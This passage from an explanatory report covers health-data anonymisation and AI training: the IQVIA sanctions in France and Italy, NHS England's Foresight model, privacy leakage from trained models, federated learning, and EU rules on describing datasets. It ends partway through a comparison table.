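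Singling out means isolating one person's record in a dataset, even without a name, as in the example of the neighbour. Linkability means being able to connect records about the same person. IQVIA's code did this within the database, and an employer could try to do it from outside by comparing the database with its own list of sick days. Inference means learning something new about a person, which is sometimes possible without finding the right record. If all seven people who match the neighbour take a drug for high blood pressure, the neighbour must take it too.

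IQVIA pointed out that its patient code was a meaningless string of characters. The Garante replied that hashing makes an identifier unreadable but leaves the record as unique as before.

IQVIA also relied on two risk assessments that it had commissioned from a company in its own group. Both rated the chance of re-identification as low. One was based on k-anonymity, a common measure of how well people are hidden in a dataset. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same values as at least k − 1 others on a chosen set of variables. With k = 5, someone who knows a patient's values for those variables will find at least five matching records and has at most a one in five chance of picking the right one. The owner of a dataset can raise k by making the variables coarser, such as by replacing years of birth with ten-year bands, or by removing unusual patients.

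The assessment produced a "final risk value" of 3, which IQVIA called a low threshold. If this means that k was 3, an outsider could have had a one in three chance of choosing the right record, which seems high for health data. The Garante mainly objected that k-anonymity covers only some of the variables, so a person may still be unique on the others.

In the neighbour's case, k depends heavily on which fields the assessors consider. If they consider only doctor, sex and year of birth, the average group has seven people, though k, the size of the smallest group, could be lower. Once they include vaccination dates, k falls to 1. Hardly any two patients have the same prescriptions on the same days over many years, so almost any calculation that used the whole record would give a k of 1.

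An assessor can reasonably leave out some variables, such as creatinine level, which a stranger is unlikely to know. But a relative may know the dates of someone's operations, and an employer may know when that person was off sick. Leaving out these facts means assuming that nobody who knows them will search the database.

### Matching with outside information

According to PPC Land, the CNIL's rapporteur, the official who prepared the case, also searched open Facebook groups for people with rare diseases. In a group for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle disease, public posts included names, prescriptions, places of care and the order of treatments. These details were enough to find a particular patient in LRX within minutes, using an ordinary internet connection, even though LRX gave each patient's location only as a cluster of nine pharmacies.

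Patients with a rare disease are the easiest to identify, so one match does not show how many of the 20 million patients someone could identify. A person who had bought only a common antibiotic would be much harder to find. LRX also does not cover everyone in France, so a record that seems to match could belong to someone else. But the example was realistic, because IQVIA had itself used LRX to study how patients with spinal muscular atrophy are treated. The CNIL's sanctions panel held that if even one person can be identified by reasonable means, the whole dataset counts as personal data.

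Researchers had found the same weakness in Australia. In August 2016 the country's health department put the billing records of about 2.9 million people online, without names. In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague showed that a few ordinary facts were often enough to pick out one person's record, and that some patients could be identified by name from public information, without breaking any encryption. They also found that making the data less precise reduced the risk only gradually and made the data substantially less useful.

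Only IQVIA's staff or an intruder could search its warehouses, so an attack was less likely than with the Australian file, which anyone could download. Neither the CNIL's statement nor the Garante's press release mentions an outsider who had identified a patient. For the Garante, it was enough that IQVIA could identify people, whether or not it meant to.

### IQVIA's defence and the SRB ruling

IQVIA's main legal argument came from a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on September 4, 2025. In that case, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had passed coded data to the consulting firm Deloitte but kept the key. HSF Kramer explains that under the ruling, the same data can be personal for the sender and anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The sender must still inform people of who will receive their data.

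The French case was almost over by then. On October 7, 2025, nine days before its scheduled hearing, IQVIA submitted its new argument that it could not identify the patients without using impractical or illegal means. The CNIL postponed the hearing to March 2026. The argument was serious because outside organisations had transformed the patient codes before the data reached the LRX warehouse.

The CNIL's panel answered that IQVIA was more than a recipient because it had designed the whole process, starting with the pharmacy software. The Garante reached the same conclusion in Italy. IQVIA owned the database there, ran commercial studies on it, and had selected and financed the add-on that supplied its data, although it had described itself as a technical and financial partner in a project led by the doctors' society.

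IQVIA was responsible for the data because it designed the process, but a company could also design a process that produced truly anonymous data. The detail in the records and the Facebook test are therefore stronger evidence that the patients were identifiable, and would be evidence against IQVIA even if it had only received the data.

IQVIA's earlier conduct also weakened its case. It had applied to the CNIL for permission to process personal data and had never disputed that the data were personal before the SRB ruling. IQVIA calls the LRX data "pseudonymised" in its notice for French pharmacies. However, its presentation materials referred to 20 million "anonymized" patients, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller*.

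French courts are unlikely to be easily persuaded that coded patient records are anonymous. On February 13, 2026, France's highest administrative court upheld fines totalling €1.8 million against three companies in the Cegedim group, which had also made this claim. The court held that pseudonymised data count as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant, for example because identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour (Conseil d'État, 2026). HSF Kramer considers the French and European rulings compatible, since both depend on what means someone could reasonably use to identify a person.

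IQVIA had two months to appeal the French decision. In Italy, the company said it reserved the right to appeal and that data protection was an absolute priority, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

The SRB ruling could still help an AI developer who receives coded records from a hospital, has no key and holds nothing to match them with. But if the developer merges in another dataset that adds exact dates or places of care for the same patients, records that were anonymous in the developer's hands may become personal data. A trained model may also reveal information about the people in its training data.

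### Names in the doctors' notes

Some of the Italian patients could be identified without any matching. The database held names, tax codes, addresses or contact details for about 3,370 patients, and health information for about 3,080 of them. Hennis reports that doctors had typed these details into free-text fields, and that the add-on copied the fields without removing the details. IQVIA had not checked what the add-on was collecting.

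These patients were only about 0.3% of the total, but no risk score based on age and sex would have detected the problem. Nor would a data dictionary, which can list the allowed values for "sex" but can describe a notes field only as text. Someone has to look at the notes. Italian tax codes have a fixed pattern of 16 letters and digits, so a simple search would have found many of them. IQVIA could also have left out the free-text fields.

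Names are harder to find because they follow no fixed pattern and may also be ordinary words. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) describes a test of 15 detection programs, including eight large language models, on 400 German hospital discharge letters and three other text collections. Maier and colleagues recommend combining 13 of the programs and removing anything that at least one flags. On the discharge letters, this caught 99.98% of the references to people but also flagged about 13% of the text that did not refer to anyone.

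At that rate, about 200 references to people would remain in a database that started with a million, so removing names reduces the risk but does not make the text anonymous. The result may not hold for Italian notes, because the test included no Italian text. On a mixed collection, the programs caught 99.1% of references to people in English but only 87.8% in Arabic.

Finding every name matters more than disguising the names cleverly. In a collection of e-mails, the combined programs missed 152 names. When Maier and colleagues removed a name only if at least two programs agreed on it, 1,816 names remained. An attacker who used a public list of common names to decode the replacements identified nobody that way. The only names the attacker got right were those the programs had missed.

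The type of replacement affects how useful the text remains. Realistic false names barely affected a program that extracted medicines from the letters, but labels such as "person" did less damage than false names when a program classified whole sections.

Other details can still identify people after their names are removed. On the original e-mails, a program that tried to match messages by the same writer ranked the right person first 72% of the time. After the names had been replaced, a program trained for the task still succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with about 0.03% by chance. The same attack did no better than chance on the discharge letters, but there were only 138 attempts. Removing every name would still leave the diagnoses, dates and codes in the rest of the database, which were enough to single out the neighbour.

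### Access controls and patients' choices

The CNIL had authorised both French warehouses on condition that IQVIA protected them. In 2021, its inspectors found that IQVIA did not regularly analyse its logs of user activity. A security system detected technical faults, and someone checked once a month who had connected, but nothing would have flagged unusual searches by an authorised employee. The sanctions panel gave the example of an employee who uses a few facts about a relative to reconstruct that person's entire treatment history.

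Users could open the EMR warehouse with only a name and password, although its authorisation required multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity such as a one-time code. LRX also lacked a second factor. Its 2018 authorisation had not required one, but Charles Russell Speechlys reports that the panel considered passwords alone out of date. Neither warehouse was separated from the rest of the company's network, so an intruder who took over one office computer might have reached the patient records. IQVIA had corrected these faults by March 2026, more than four years after the inspections.

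Patients had little chance to refuse. Inspectors visited four Paris pharmacies that supplied data to LRX and found that none told customers about it. Roughly 4,000 other pharmacies had refused to supply data to LRX, but their software still sent customers' records to the first outside organisation, whose job was to filter them out. The CNIL ordered IQVIA to stop these transfers and make sure pharmacies inform their customers. IQVIA had six months to comply, after which it would owe €10,000 for each day of delay.

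The EMR authorisation also required a way to find the records of patients who later objected to their use, and IQVIA had no working procedure for this. The requirement makes sense only for pseudonymised data, because nobody could remove a patient's record on request without being able to tell which one it was.

### The case for lasting codes

Medical researchers have good reason to want each patient's code to stay the same from year to year. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients take a drug, and three years later 30 of those 1,000 (3%) have kidney disease, compared with 90 of the other 9,000 (1%). That difference would be a reason to investigate the drug. If every patient's code changed each January, researchers would see 1,000 people taking the drug in one year and 120 with kidney disease three years later, but they could not tell how many of those 120 had taken the drug.

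The OpenSAFELY study of COVID-19 deaths and the Delphi-2M model both needed records that followed individuals over time. Trevisan & Cuonzo's *Did I Really Anonymize That Data?* (2023) notes that institutions use the THIN database, which holds records from several European countries, to study diseases, medical care and the approval of medicines.

Neither regulator banned such codes. The CNIL had authorised both French warehouses, and CNIL (2025) covers the authorisation of a further IQVIA health data warehouse. The Garante said IQVIA could keep using the Italian database if, within 120 days, it found a legal basis, informed the patients, assessed the risks to them and formally appointed the doctors to handle the data on its behalf. Alternatively, the doctors could anonymise the records themselves, under safeguards the Garante specified.

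A patient code can also last without linking all of a patient's records. EMR gives each patient a different code at each doctor, so someone who finds a patient's record at one practice can't use the code to find their records at another. But a patient who sees a family doctor and a heart specialist then appears as two people, each with half a medical history. As with the N3C patients whose earlier care took place elsewhere, a model could treat the missing records as a sign of good health.

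For many studies, it would be better to keep the lasting code inside a secure data environment and give each study its own codes. Researchers could then follow patients within a study, but nobody could use the codes to join the files from two studies. Studies could use months instead of exact dates where possible, or shifted dates as in N3C. IQVIA already gave the drug companies that were its clients in Italy only aggregated results, so they did not need the individual records.

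The data dictionary could also include a column for whether people outside the health service are likely to know a patient's value for each variable. Vaccination dates, operations and sick leave would get a "yes", and so would every free-text field until someone had checked it. Anyone calculating k-anonymity would then have to include those variables or explain why not.

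## A model trained on the linked health records of England

NHS England, which runs the English health service, keeps linked records of almost everyone in the country in its own secure data environment. Researchers at University College London and King's College London used these records to train Foresight, a model that predicts the next events in a person's medical history. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after doctors objected to its use of general practice records gathered for COVID-19 research, according to *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025).

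### Which records the project linked

A public register of research projects lists 29 datasets that Foresight accessed (HDR UK's *CCU078*). HDR UK, or Health Data Research UK, is the institute whose British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre arranged the access. Most of the datasets existed for other reasons:

| Kind of record | Examples | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General practice | Diagnoses and other coded entries | COVID-19 planning and research |
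| COVID-19 | Tests, vaccinations, adverse reactions | Tracking the virus and the vaccines |
| Hospital | Admissions, outpatient visits, emergency care | Running and paying for hospitals |
| Clinical audits | Heart attacks, strokes, intensive care | Checking the quality of treatment |
| Medicines | Drugs dispensed by pharmacies | Paying the pharmacies |
| Deaths | Death registrations | Legal record |

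The project may not have used all of the datasets. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025), a set of slides by one of the developers, reports eight datasets, 57 million people and about 8 billion events. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports the same number of people but more than 10 billion events, recorded from November 2018 to December 2023. A project poster, *Foresight-SDE*, reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events. These figures work out at about 140, 175 and 255 events per person. They may describe different versions of the data, but anyone repeating the work would need to know which version was used to train which model.

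The 29 datasets do not include the COVID-19 ethnic category dataset, which combines the health service's best information on each person's ethnicity. The campaign group medConfidential noticed that it is also missing from the researchers' own list, and suspects that the researchers either cut corners by not using it or used it without listing it. They may instead have taken ethnicity from the general practice and hospital records, and the errors described earlier would then weaken their planned comparison of results by ethnicity.

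### How Foresight makes a prediction

The developers had already built a smaller model, described in *Foresight* (2022), from the records of two London hospital trusts and an American intensive-care dataset. For that model, software first turned doctors' notes into medical concepts. The national model uses only coded records, which NHS England describes as "broad but shallow" because they lack notes, blood tests and scans.

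Like Delphi-2M, Foresight treats a medical history as a sentence. Its vocabulary has 40,000 items, including codes for diagnoses, operations and drugs. Each history also contains the person's age, the calendar date and fixed facts about the person. The model has 243 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ellershaw reports that training took four days on eight graphics processors.

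To estimate a risk, the model generates many possible futures for the same person. If 30 of 1,000 futures include a heart attack within a year, the predicted risk is 3%. Rare diseases need far more simulations. An event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 would be absent from all 1,000 futures about 90% of the time, and its predicted risk would then be zero.

The data also limit what the model can learn. As in UK Biobank, illnesses recorded before the data begin are missing, and here the data begin only in late 2018. Most of the records come from the pandemic, when many people avoided or could not get routine care. Including the calendar date should help the model adjust for this, but illnesses that went undiagnosed will still be missing from the records.

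Ellershaw's evaluation plan was good. The team meant to predict about 1,500 diseases, both over the whole of 2023 and in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection, and to compare the results with a simple model that ignored the order of events. They also planned to check whether the predicted risks matched actual rates of disease, and to report results by age, sex, ethnicity, phase of the pandemic and number of recorded events. The breakdown by number of events would show how well the model worked for people with sparse records.

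### Has anyone shown that it works?

The researchers published a preprint about the national model in August 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that the preprint confirms there is "no evidence of success". The preprint passage quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* supports a narrower claim. Before NHS England suspended their access, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training data. They had generated predictions and calculated performance figures, but had not asked to export them from the secure environment.

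There is therefore no public evidence that Foresight predicts anything accurately, and none that it fails. The evaluation exists, but outsiders can't see it.

medConfidential also asks what the optimistic statements of 2025 were based on, if no results had left the environment. Approved colleagues could have looked at results inside it, so the statements do not prove that anyone broke the export rules. The announcement by NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the project, mostly described what the model might do. NHS England went further when it wrote that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". A table of overall accuracy for each disease would have contained no individual's record, and the team could have asked to release one before announcing the project.

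### The objection from doctors

On May 29, 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The doctors had not known that the COVID-19 records were being used to train an AI model, and were unsure whether NHS England had followed the right process. RCGP (2025) warned that people would lose trust if their data were used beyond what they had given permission for.

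The doctors had both a legal and an ethical interest. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each general practice decides how to share its patients' records and is accountable for them.

NHS England replied that it had a data sharing agreement with the research consortium and that a group representing general practitioners had reviewed it. Only approved researchers could use the data, and NHS staff checked all results before release. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer investigated, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

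Both accounts can be true, because an agreement with a consortium can cover projects nobody had thought of when it was signed. In a complaint to the ICO, medConfidential (2025) pointed out that NHS England's register of data uses had one relevant line from 2020, which did not describe Foresight. HDR UK dates the project's approval to December 22, 2023. A doctor who supported the agreement early in the pandemic would have had no reason to expect a generative model three years later.

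### Was it COVID-19 research?

According to HDR UK's register entry, the project has a purpose related to COVID-19. The entry explains that earlier models each predicted a single outcome, such as death after entering hospital with the virus, and that a general model could help identify vulnerable people in a future pandemic. The pandemic also disrupted care for many other diseases, so studying its indirect effects requires data on those diseases.

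But predicting 1,500 diseases in 2023 is hard to distinguish from general medical prediction. If that counts as research on the indirect effects of COVID-19, the restriction rules out very little. The same entry mentions screening for disease and simulating drug trials, and NHS England listed uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" among the next steps.

medConfidential accuses the project of barely mentioning the restriction until the row began. At least one news report did mention it from the start. On May 8, 2025, weeks before the doctors' letter, Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) stated that the model was limited to COVID-19 research.

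Such limits are harder to enforce on a general model than on a study of one question, because a trained model can answer new questions without anyone opening the patients' records again. In Ellershaw's slides, the terms of the data agreement address this by covering the model and its predictions as well as the records.

People involved also described the data in different ways. HDR UK called it "de-personalised", NHS England called it "de-identified", and a supporter quoted by the British Heart Foundation called it "anonymous". As the IQVIA cases showed, removing names does not make linked histories anonymous. medConfidential reports that the ICO regards the Foresight records as personal data.

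### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

The project was still paused in late 2026. medConfidential reports that the ICO treated NHS England, not HDR UK, as responsible for the data and accepted that this was a COVID-19 project. It also says the ICO found a failure to follow NHS England's rules, which is difficult to reconcile with medConfidential's own account that the complaint fell away. The investigation report does not seem to be public. The ICO withheld part of the correspondence between the two bodies when someone requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

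medConfidential's main complaint is that HDR UK approved the project internally and never sent it to NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data. Other projects from the same consortium did go to that group after the dispute began, and medConfidential says most of them needed improvement. This does not show that the group would have rejected Foresight, but it would have been a chance to settle the question of purpose before training.

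In 2026 the government changed the rules with a new legal direction that allowed wider use of the pandemic records, beginning with UK Biobank. One critic quoted by Pulse called the plan a "quiet bait and switch" and argued that the Department of Health and Social Care expected doctors to tell patients something it knew was untrue. The case for the change is stronger for UK Biobank than it was for Foresight, because UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to the use of their medical records when they joined, whereas nobody asked the 57 million people in Foresight.

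A survey of more than 130,000 Scottish schoolchildren had a similar problem. The form said that pupils' answers, some of them about sexual experiences, would not be shared, but a separate government website said that researchers might receive individual answers. After an outcry, the Scottish government and researchers deleted data from the survey.

A data dictionary could prevent some of these disputes by recording, for each source, what people were told, which purposes the law allowed and when permission ended. When researchers link several sources, the strictest terms should apply to the combined file unless someone with authority changes them. Under that rule, the COVID-19 limit on the general practice records would have applied to Foresight's whole file.

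### How a trained model can reveal a patient's history

Foresight has too few parameters to hold a copy of the records. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the model has about 3.9 billion bits for 8 billion events, or about half a bit per event. Picking one item from a vocabulary of 40,000 takes about 15 bits if all items are equally likely. The model must therefore learn general patterns, but it still has room to memorise some unusual histories.

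Suppose only one woman in the data had a certain rare disease and a liver transplant at 34, and her next diagnosis was HIV. A relative who knows about the disease and the transplant could enter both into the model and ask for the next diagnosis. If the model gives HIV a probability of 40%, but would have given 0.1% if trained without her record, it has memorised part of her history. A high probability alone isn't enough to show this, because it may reflect a real medical connection. Language models memorise repeated text more readily, so a linkage error that leaves the same person in the file twice could make the model more likely to memorise that person's history.

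A model can also reveal that someone was in its training data. An attacker who has a person's history can check whether the model predicts it unusually well. For Foresight this would reveal little, because almost everyone in England was eligible. It could reveal more for the 2022 model, because one of its sources contained only people with serious mental illness. Suppose a test flags 50% of the people in such a dataset and 1% of everyone else. If a person had a 1% chance of being in it, a positive result would raise that to 34%.

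medConfidential argues that large models embed patient data in a way nobody can check. This is too strong. Developers can insert invented patients before training and then see whether the model completes their histories better than it completes similar histories it never saw. Such a test can find leaks, though it can't prove that there are none. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) makes the case for auditing models that generate artificial health records as developers audit language models, and Foresight also generates medical histories. If its developers ran such tests, the results are still inside the secure environment.

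Differential privacy offers a stronger safeguard. It adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. In its simplest form, for any possible result of training:

probability with the patient's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 1, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 2.7, so someone who started out 50% sure that a patient was in the training data could become at most 73% sure. However, the noise hides rare patterns first. A model trained this way would lose the most accuracy for minority groups and patients with rare diseases, and NHS England wanted population-wide data partly to study these groups.

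Foresight has stayed inside the secure environment, which limits who can query it. Staff can check a table of results for small counts before release, but they cannot check the model's 243 million parameters the same way. medConfidential therefore proposes testing models inside the environment and releasing only the findings. This would work well for research, but a hospital that wanted predictions for its own patients would still need access to the model, perhaps through a service that accepts a patient's history and returns only a few approved risk estimates.

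### Copies, secure environments and federated learning

The three main ways for researchers to work with records from many sources are to receive copies, to work inside a secure data environment, and to use federated learning, in which each site trains the model on its own records and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator.

| | Copies | Secure data environment | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
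| What leaves the data holder | Patient records | Checked results | Model updates |
| Can the holder stop the work? | No, once copies exist | Yes | Yes, but not undo past updates |
| Main privacy risk | Lost or leaked copies | Misuse by approved users | Updates or model reveal records |
| Can researchers compare values from different sources? | Yes | Yes | No |

UK Biobank's recent history shows the danger of distributing copies of health data. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) cites a Guardian report of March 14, 2026 that confidential health records from the study had been exposed online. medConfidential writes that many copies leaked, and that UK Biobank's analysis platform had a function for downloading all the data. The group estimates that the tables total about 20 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. A platform that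 lets users download all the data offers little more protection than sending them copies.

A leaked copy can also become more dangerous over time. In Canada Healthwatch's *Health data sharing across provinces* (2026), the researchers Dean Regier and Bret Nestor give the example of a breach of Alberta's voter registry that exposed the names and contact details of nearly three million people. The registry held no health information, but someone could use the leaked details to help identify people in a health dataset that had seemed safe when it was released.

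NHS England could pause Foresight because both the records and the model were on its own system. But according to medConfidential, projects in the consortium could open any data the consortium held, so it is impossible to tell which datasets each project used. Giving each project only the files it needs, and logging which ones it opens, would make this clear and would have explained the gap between 29 datasets and eight.

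Federated learning avoids a central store that someone could copy or steal. Regier and Nestor point out that it moves the privacy problem from the dataset to the model, since parameters can reveal training data. A site's update may reveal more than the finished model if it comes from only a few patients. Sites can encrypt their updates so that the coordinator sees only the total, but the finished model may still have memorised some training data. Regier and Nestor want independent privacy tests before Canadian provinces join VITAL, a federated platform that has received more than $100 million.

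### Why federated learning can hide mismatched definitions

As in any federated analysis, nobody can look at the sources side by side. Suppose two hospitals train a simple model in which the log-odds of kidney failure rise by 1 for every 1 mg/dL of creatinine. Hospital A reports creatinine in mg/dL and finds a coefficient of 1, while Hospital B reports it in µmol/L and finds 1 ÷ 88.4, or 0.0113. Both are right, but the coordinator averages them and sends back 0.506, which is wrong for both hospitals.

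| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine as recorded | 3 | 265 |
| Correct addition to the log-odds | 3 | 3 |
| Addition after averaging | 1.5 | 134 |

The two patients have the same kidney function. In a pooled file, an analyst would see 3 and 265 in one column and suspect the units. The coordinator sees only two coefficients, which could also differ because the hospitals treat different patients.

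An error this large would produce absurd predictions at Hospital B, but a smaller one may go unnoticed. If one hospital records unanswered smoking questions as "no", its local model will show a weaker link between smoking and disease, and averaging the local models will weaken the link for every hospital. Some developers avoid the problem of units by converting each result to its rank within the hospital. The model then treats the top tenth at a kidney clinic as equal to the top tenth elsewhere, even though the clinic's patients are much sicker.

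Differences in how the sites prepare their data can also distort comparisons between them. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) uses intensive-care records from three American hospital systems:

| Source | Patients | Years | Patients used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 22,000 | 2018–2024 | Most recent fifth |
| Northwestern Medicine | 65,758 | 2018–2024 | Most recent fifth |
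| Beth Israel Deaconess (MIMIC-IV) | 34,495 | 2008–2022 | Random fifth |

The researchers could not test on the latest patients at Beth Israel Deaconess because that dataset has randomly shifted dates. A lower score in Chicago could therefore reflect changes in medical practice over time rather than a poorer fit to Chicago's patients. If a coordinator weights the three sites by number of patients, a common method, Northwestern's definitions will account for 54% of the average.

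Before training, sites can withhold small counts and then exchange the range, median, unit and share of missing values for each variable. Comparing the medians would immediately reveal the creatinine error, and a difference in smoking rates would at least prompt someone to check what each hospital records when nobody has asked the patient about smoking.

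## Rules for describing health datasets: STANDING Together and the European Health Data Space

Hospitals can find mismatched definitions only if each one describes its data, and many data holders do this badly or not at all. Two recent attempts to improve these descriptions are STANDING Together, a voluntary standard, and the European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU law that authorities can enforce with fines. STANDING Together recommends more detail than the EHDS requires, particularly about the people in a dataset.

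### How researchers wrote STANDING Together

The project began in December 2021 with a review of existing guidance on making health datasets diverse and fair. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (Arora, Alderman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers screened more than 10,000 records and kept 30. Only four of these came from international teams spanning several disciplines. The researchers also surveyed experts, who generally wanted guidelines but disagreed about how to put them into practice.

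*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team then wrote 30 draft recommendations and put them to a Delphi study, in which people vote and comment in several rounds while the organisers revise the text. The first round had 194 voters, the second had 106, and a third, which covered one late addition, had 71. About 30% were computer or data scientists, 20% were health professionals and 16% were members of the public. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham, removed three recommendations and added one, which left 29.

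The online votes eliminated no recommendations, because one would have been dropped only if 75% of voters wanted to exclude it. The meeting was stricter and kept only those with at least 70% support. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired voters may have accepted most items without much thought. The process shows that many people consider these items important, but not that following them makes medical AI fairer.

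### What STANDING Together asks for

Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who create datasets. These matter most when someone merges data:

| Subject | What the description should include |
|---|---|
| Origin | Where each part of the data arose, why the creators chose it, and what patients were told about its use |
| Merging | How the creators selected each source and decided to combine them, especially if they regrouped people |
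| Changes | Every modification, the reason and the method, ideally with the original values kept |
| Missing groups | Who is absent and why |
| Missing values | How many there are, their causes, whether they differ between groups, and whether anyone filled them in |
| Known limits | Any known or suspected error or bias |

The standard distinguishes a data origin, such as treatment at a particular hospital, from a source dataset, an existing dataset that someone has copied from. Recording both would have exposed the "Frankenstein" X-ray collections, because two collections with different names would have listed the same origin.

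People who merge datasets can refer to the existing description of each source if it is still accurate, but often it will not be. For example, if they drop every patient with an incomplete record, the original description of who is in the dataset no longer applies.

The other 11 recommendations are for developers. Before testing a model, they should name the groups it might serve badly. They should then report its results for each of these groups, look for problems in other groups, and explain how they will manage the remaining risks once the model is in use. They should also report the limits of their data and any difference between the dataset's purpose and the model's. These recommendations complement reporting checklists such as TRIPOD+AI.

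Under the standard, a developer who can't describe a dataset need only say so and explain why. Someone who trained a model on the Kaggle stroke file could therefore satisfy this item by admitting that the file's origin was unknown, which would warn readers but wouldn't improve the model.

### What the European Health Data Space requires

The EHDS, or Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will let researchers and companies apply to use health records from across the EU, including to train and test AI. It requires each EU country to appoint at least one health data access body to decide on these applications.

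Hospitals, registries, companies and other data holders must give the access body a description of each dataset and check the description at least once a year. The access body publishes these descriptions in an online catalogue, covering the source, scope, main characteristics and nature of the data, and the conditions for using them. Individual researchers and very small companies are exempt unless their country decides otherwise. A company that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

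A dataset can also carry a data quality and utility label. The label is compulsory if public money supported the collection and processing of the data, and optional otherwise. It covers the data dictionary, the source, the completeness and accuracy of the data, the population, and any merging or links with other datasets. Data holders apply the label themselves, but must give the access body enough documentation to check it. If the dataset does not meet the label's requirements, the access body must revoke the label. The law does not specify what the data dictionary must contain.

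Researchers can analyse individual records only inside a secure data environment. The records must be anonymous, but the access body can provide pseudonymised ones if the applicant shows that anonymous records would defeat the purpose of the study. Staff must check every download to make sure it contains no personal data. The article on downloads has no specific rule for trained models, although the Foresight case showed that a model can also reveal patients' histories.

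Applicants who want to bring another dataset into the environment must describe it beforehand. This lets the access body consider whether combining the datasets would make patients easier to identify. The records must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry, but a researcher can ask the access body to keep the formula used to create the dataset. A later team could then repeat the merge if the sources still exist.

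Users must not identify anyone in the data, or try to. The maximum fine for a company is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the access body can also bar offenders from access for up to five years. The ban makes no exception for researchers who want to test whether data are anonymous, as Culnane and colleagues did with the Australian billing records. Access bodies will need some other way to arrange such tests.

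Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. An opt-out does not affect permits the access body has already issued, so two studies of the same dataset may include different people depending on when each got its permit. Countries can let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out for certain public health purposes. If a data holder no longer needs to know who the patients are, it does not have to collect identifying information just to find those who opted out, so some records of people who opted out may remain in a merged file. A description should give the date on which opt-outs were last applied and, if possible, the number of people removed, since those who opt out may differ from those who stay.

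### The AI Act and the timetable

The EHDS mainly regulates access to data, while the EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones. Under Article 10, developers must know where their data came from and why any personal data were originally collected. They must manage steps such as labelling, cleaning and combining data. They must also look for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination, and identify important gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

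An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The combined timetable is now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 26, 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify the dataset descriptions, the label and the secure environments |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act |
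| August 2, 2028 | AI Act duties begin for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |
| March 26, 2029 | The catalogue, label, secure environments, ban on re-identification and opt-out begin to apply |
| March 26, 2031 | The EHDS extends to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts and surveys, and data on social and environmental influences on health |

Developers will therefore have to account for the origins of their data before data holders have to describe the data. The two laws' requirements should eventually be compatible, because the Commission must take Article 10 into account when it designs the label. A developer could then use the label as part of its own evidence.

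### Progress on the catalogue and label in 2026

Work on the catalogue is further along than work on the label. The Commission consulted on the minimum contents of a dataset description from April 14 to May 12, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation on minimum metadata elements* (2026). It adopted the rules on September 18 as Implementing Regulation 2026/2098, which Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, covers in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2098* (2026).

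The descriptions will use HealthDCAT-AP, a catalogue format whose standard fields and terms let researchers search datasets from several countries at once. The European Commission's documentation for release 7 divides datasets into public, restricted and non-public. TEHDAS2's *Guideline for data holders on data description* helps hospitals and other holders work out whether the law covers their data and how to fill in the fields.

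The label is still mainly a research project, run by QUANTUM, an EU-funded group of 36 partners. According to CESSDA's *New Report from QUANTUM Reveals Fragmented Data Quality Landscape* (2026), the group surveyed 27 institutions in 13 European countries and reviewed 66 open-source tools for checking data quality. As the title suggests, the institutions had no common approach. If two hospitals measure completeness differently, their labels, like their data, will be hard to compare.

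The group has also tested its labelling tool with data holders in the project, according to QUANTUM's *Deliverable 3.1. Assessment report on the implementation process*. These holders are probably more willing and better prepared than most. In May, QUANTUM (2026) published 11 recommendations but left open how far the label should be compulsory and who would provide the resources to check it. The Commission does not seem to have published a draft of its rules for the label, which are due by March 2027.

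### One entry under each set of rules

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 patients to a merged file with a column called "smoker". Hospital A asked 900 of its patients and left the other 100 blank. Hospital B asked 600, and its software entered "no" for the other 400. This is what each set of rules would require, or in the case of STANDING Together recommend, that the documentation for this column include:

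| Information | STANDING Together | EHDS | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers come from the care records of Hospitals A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
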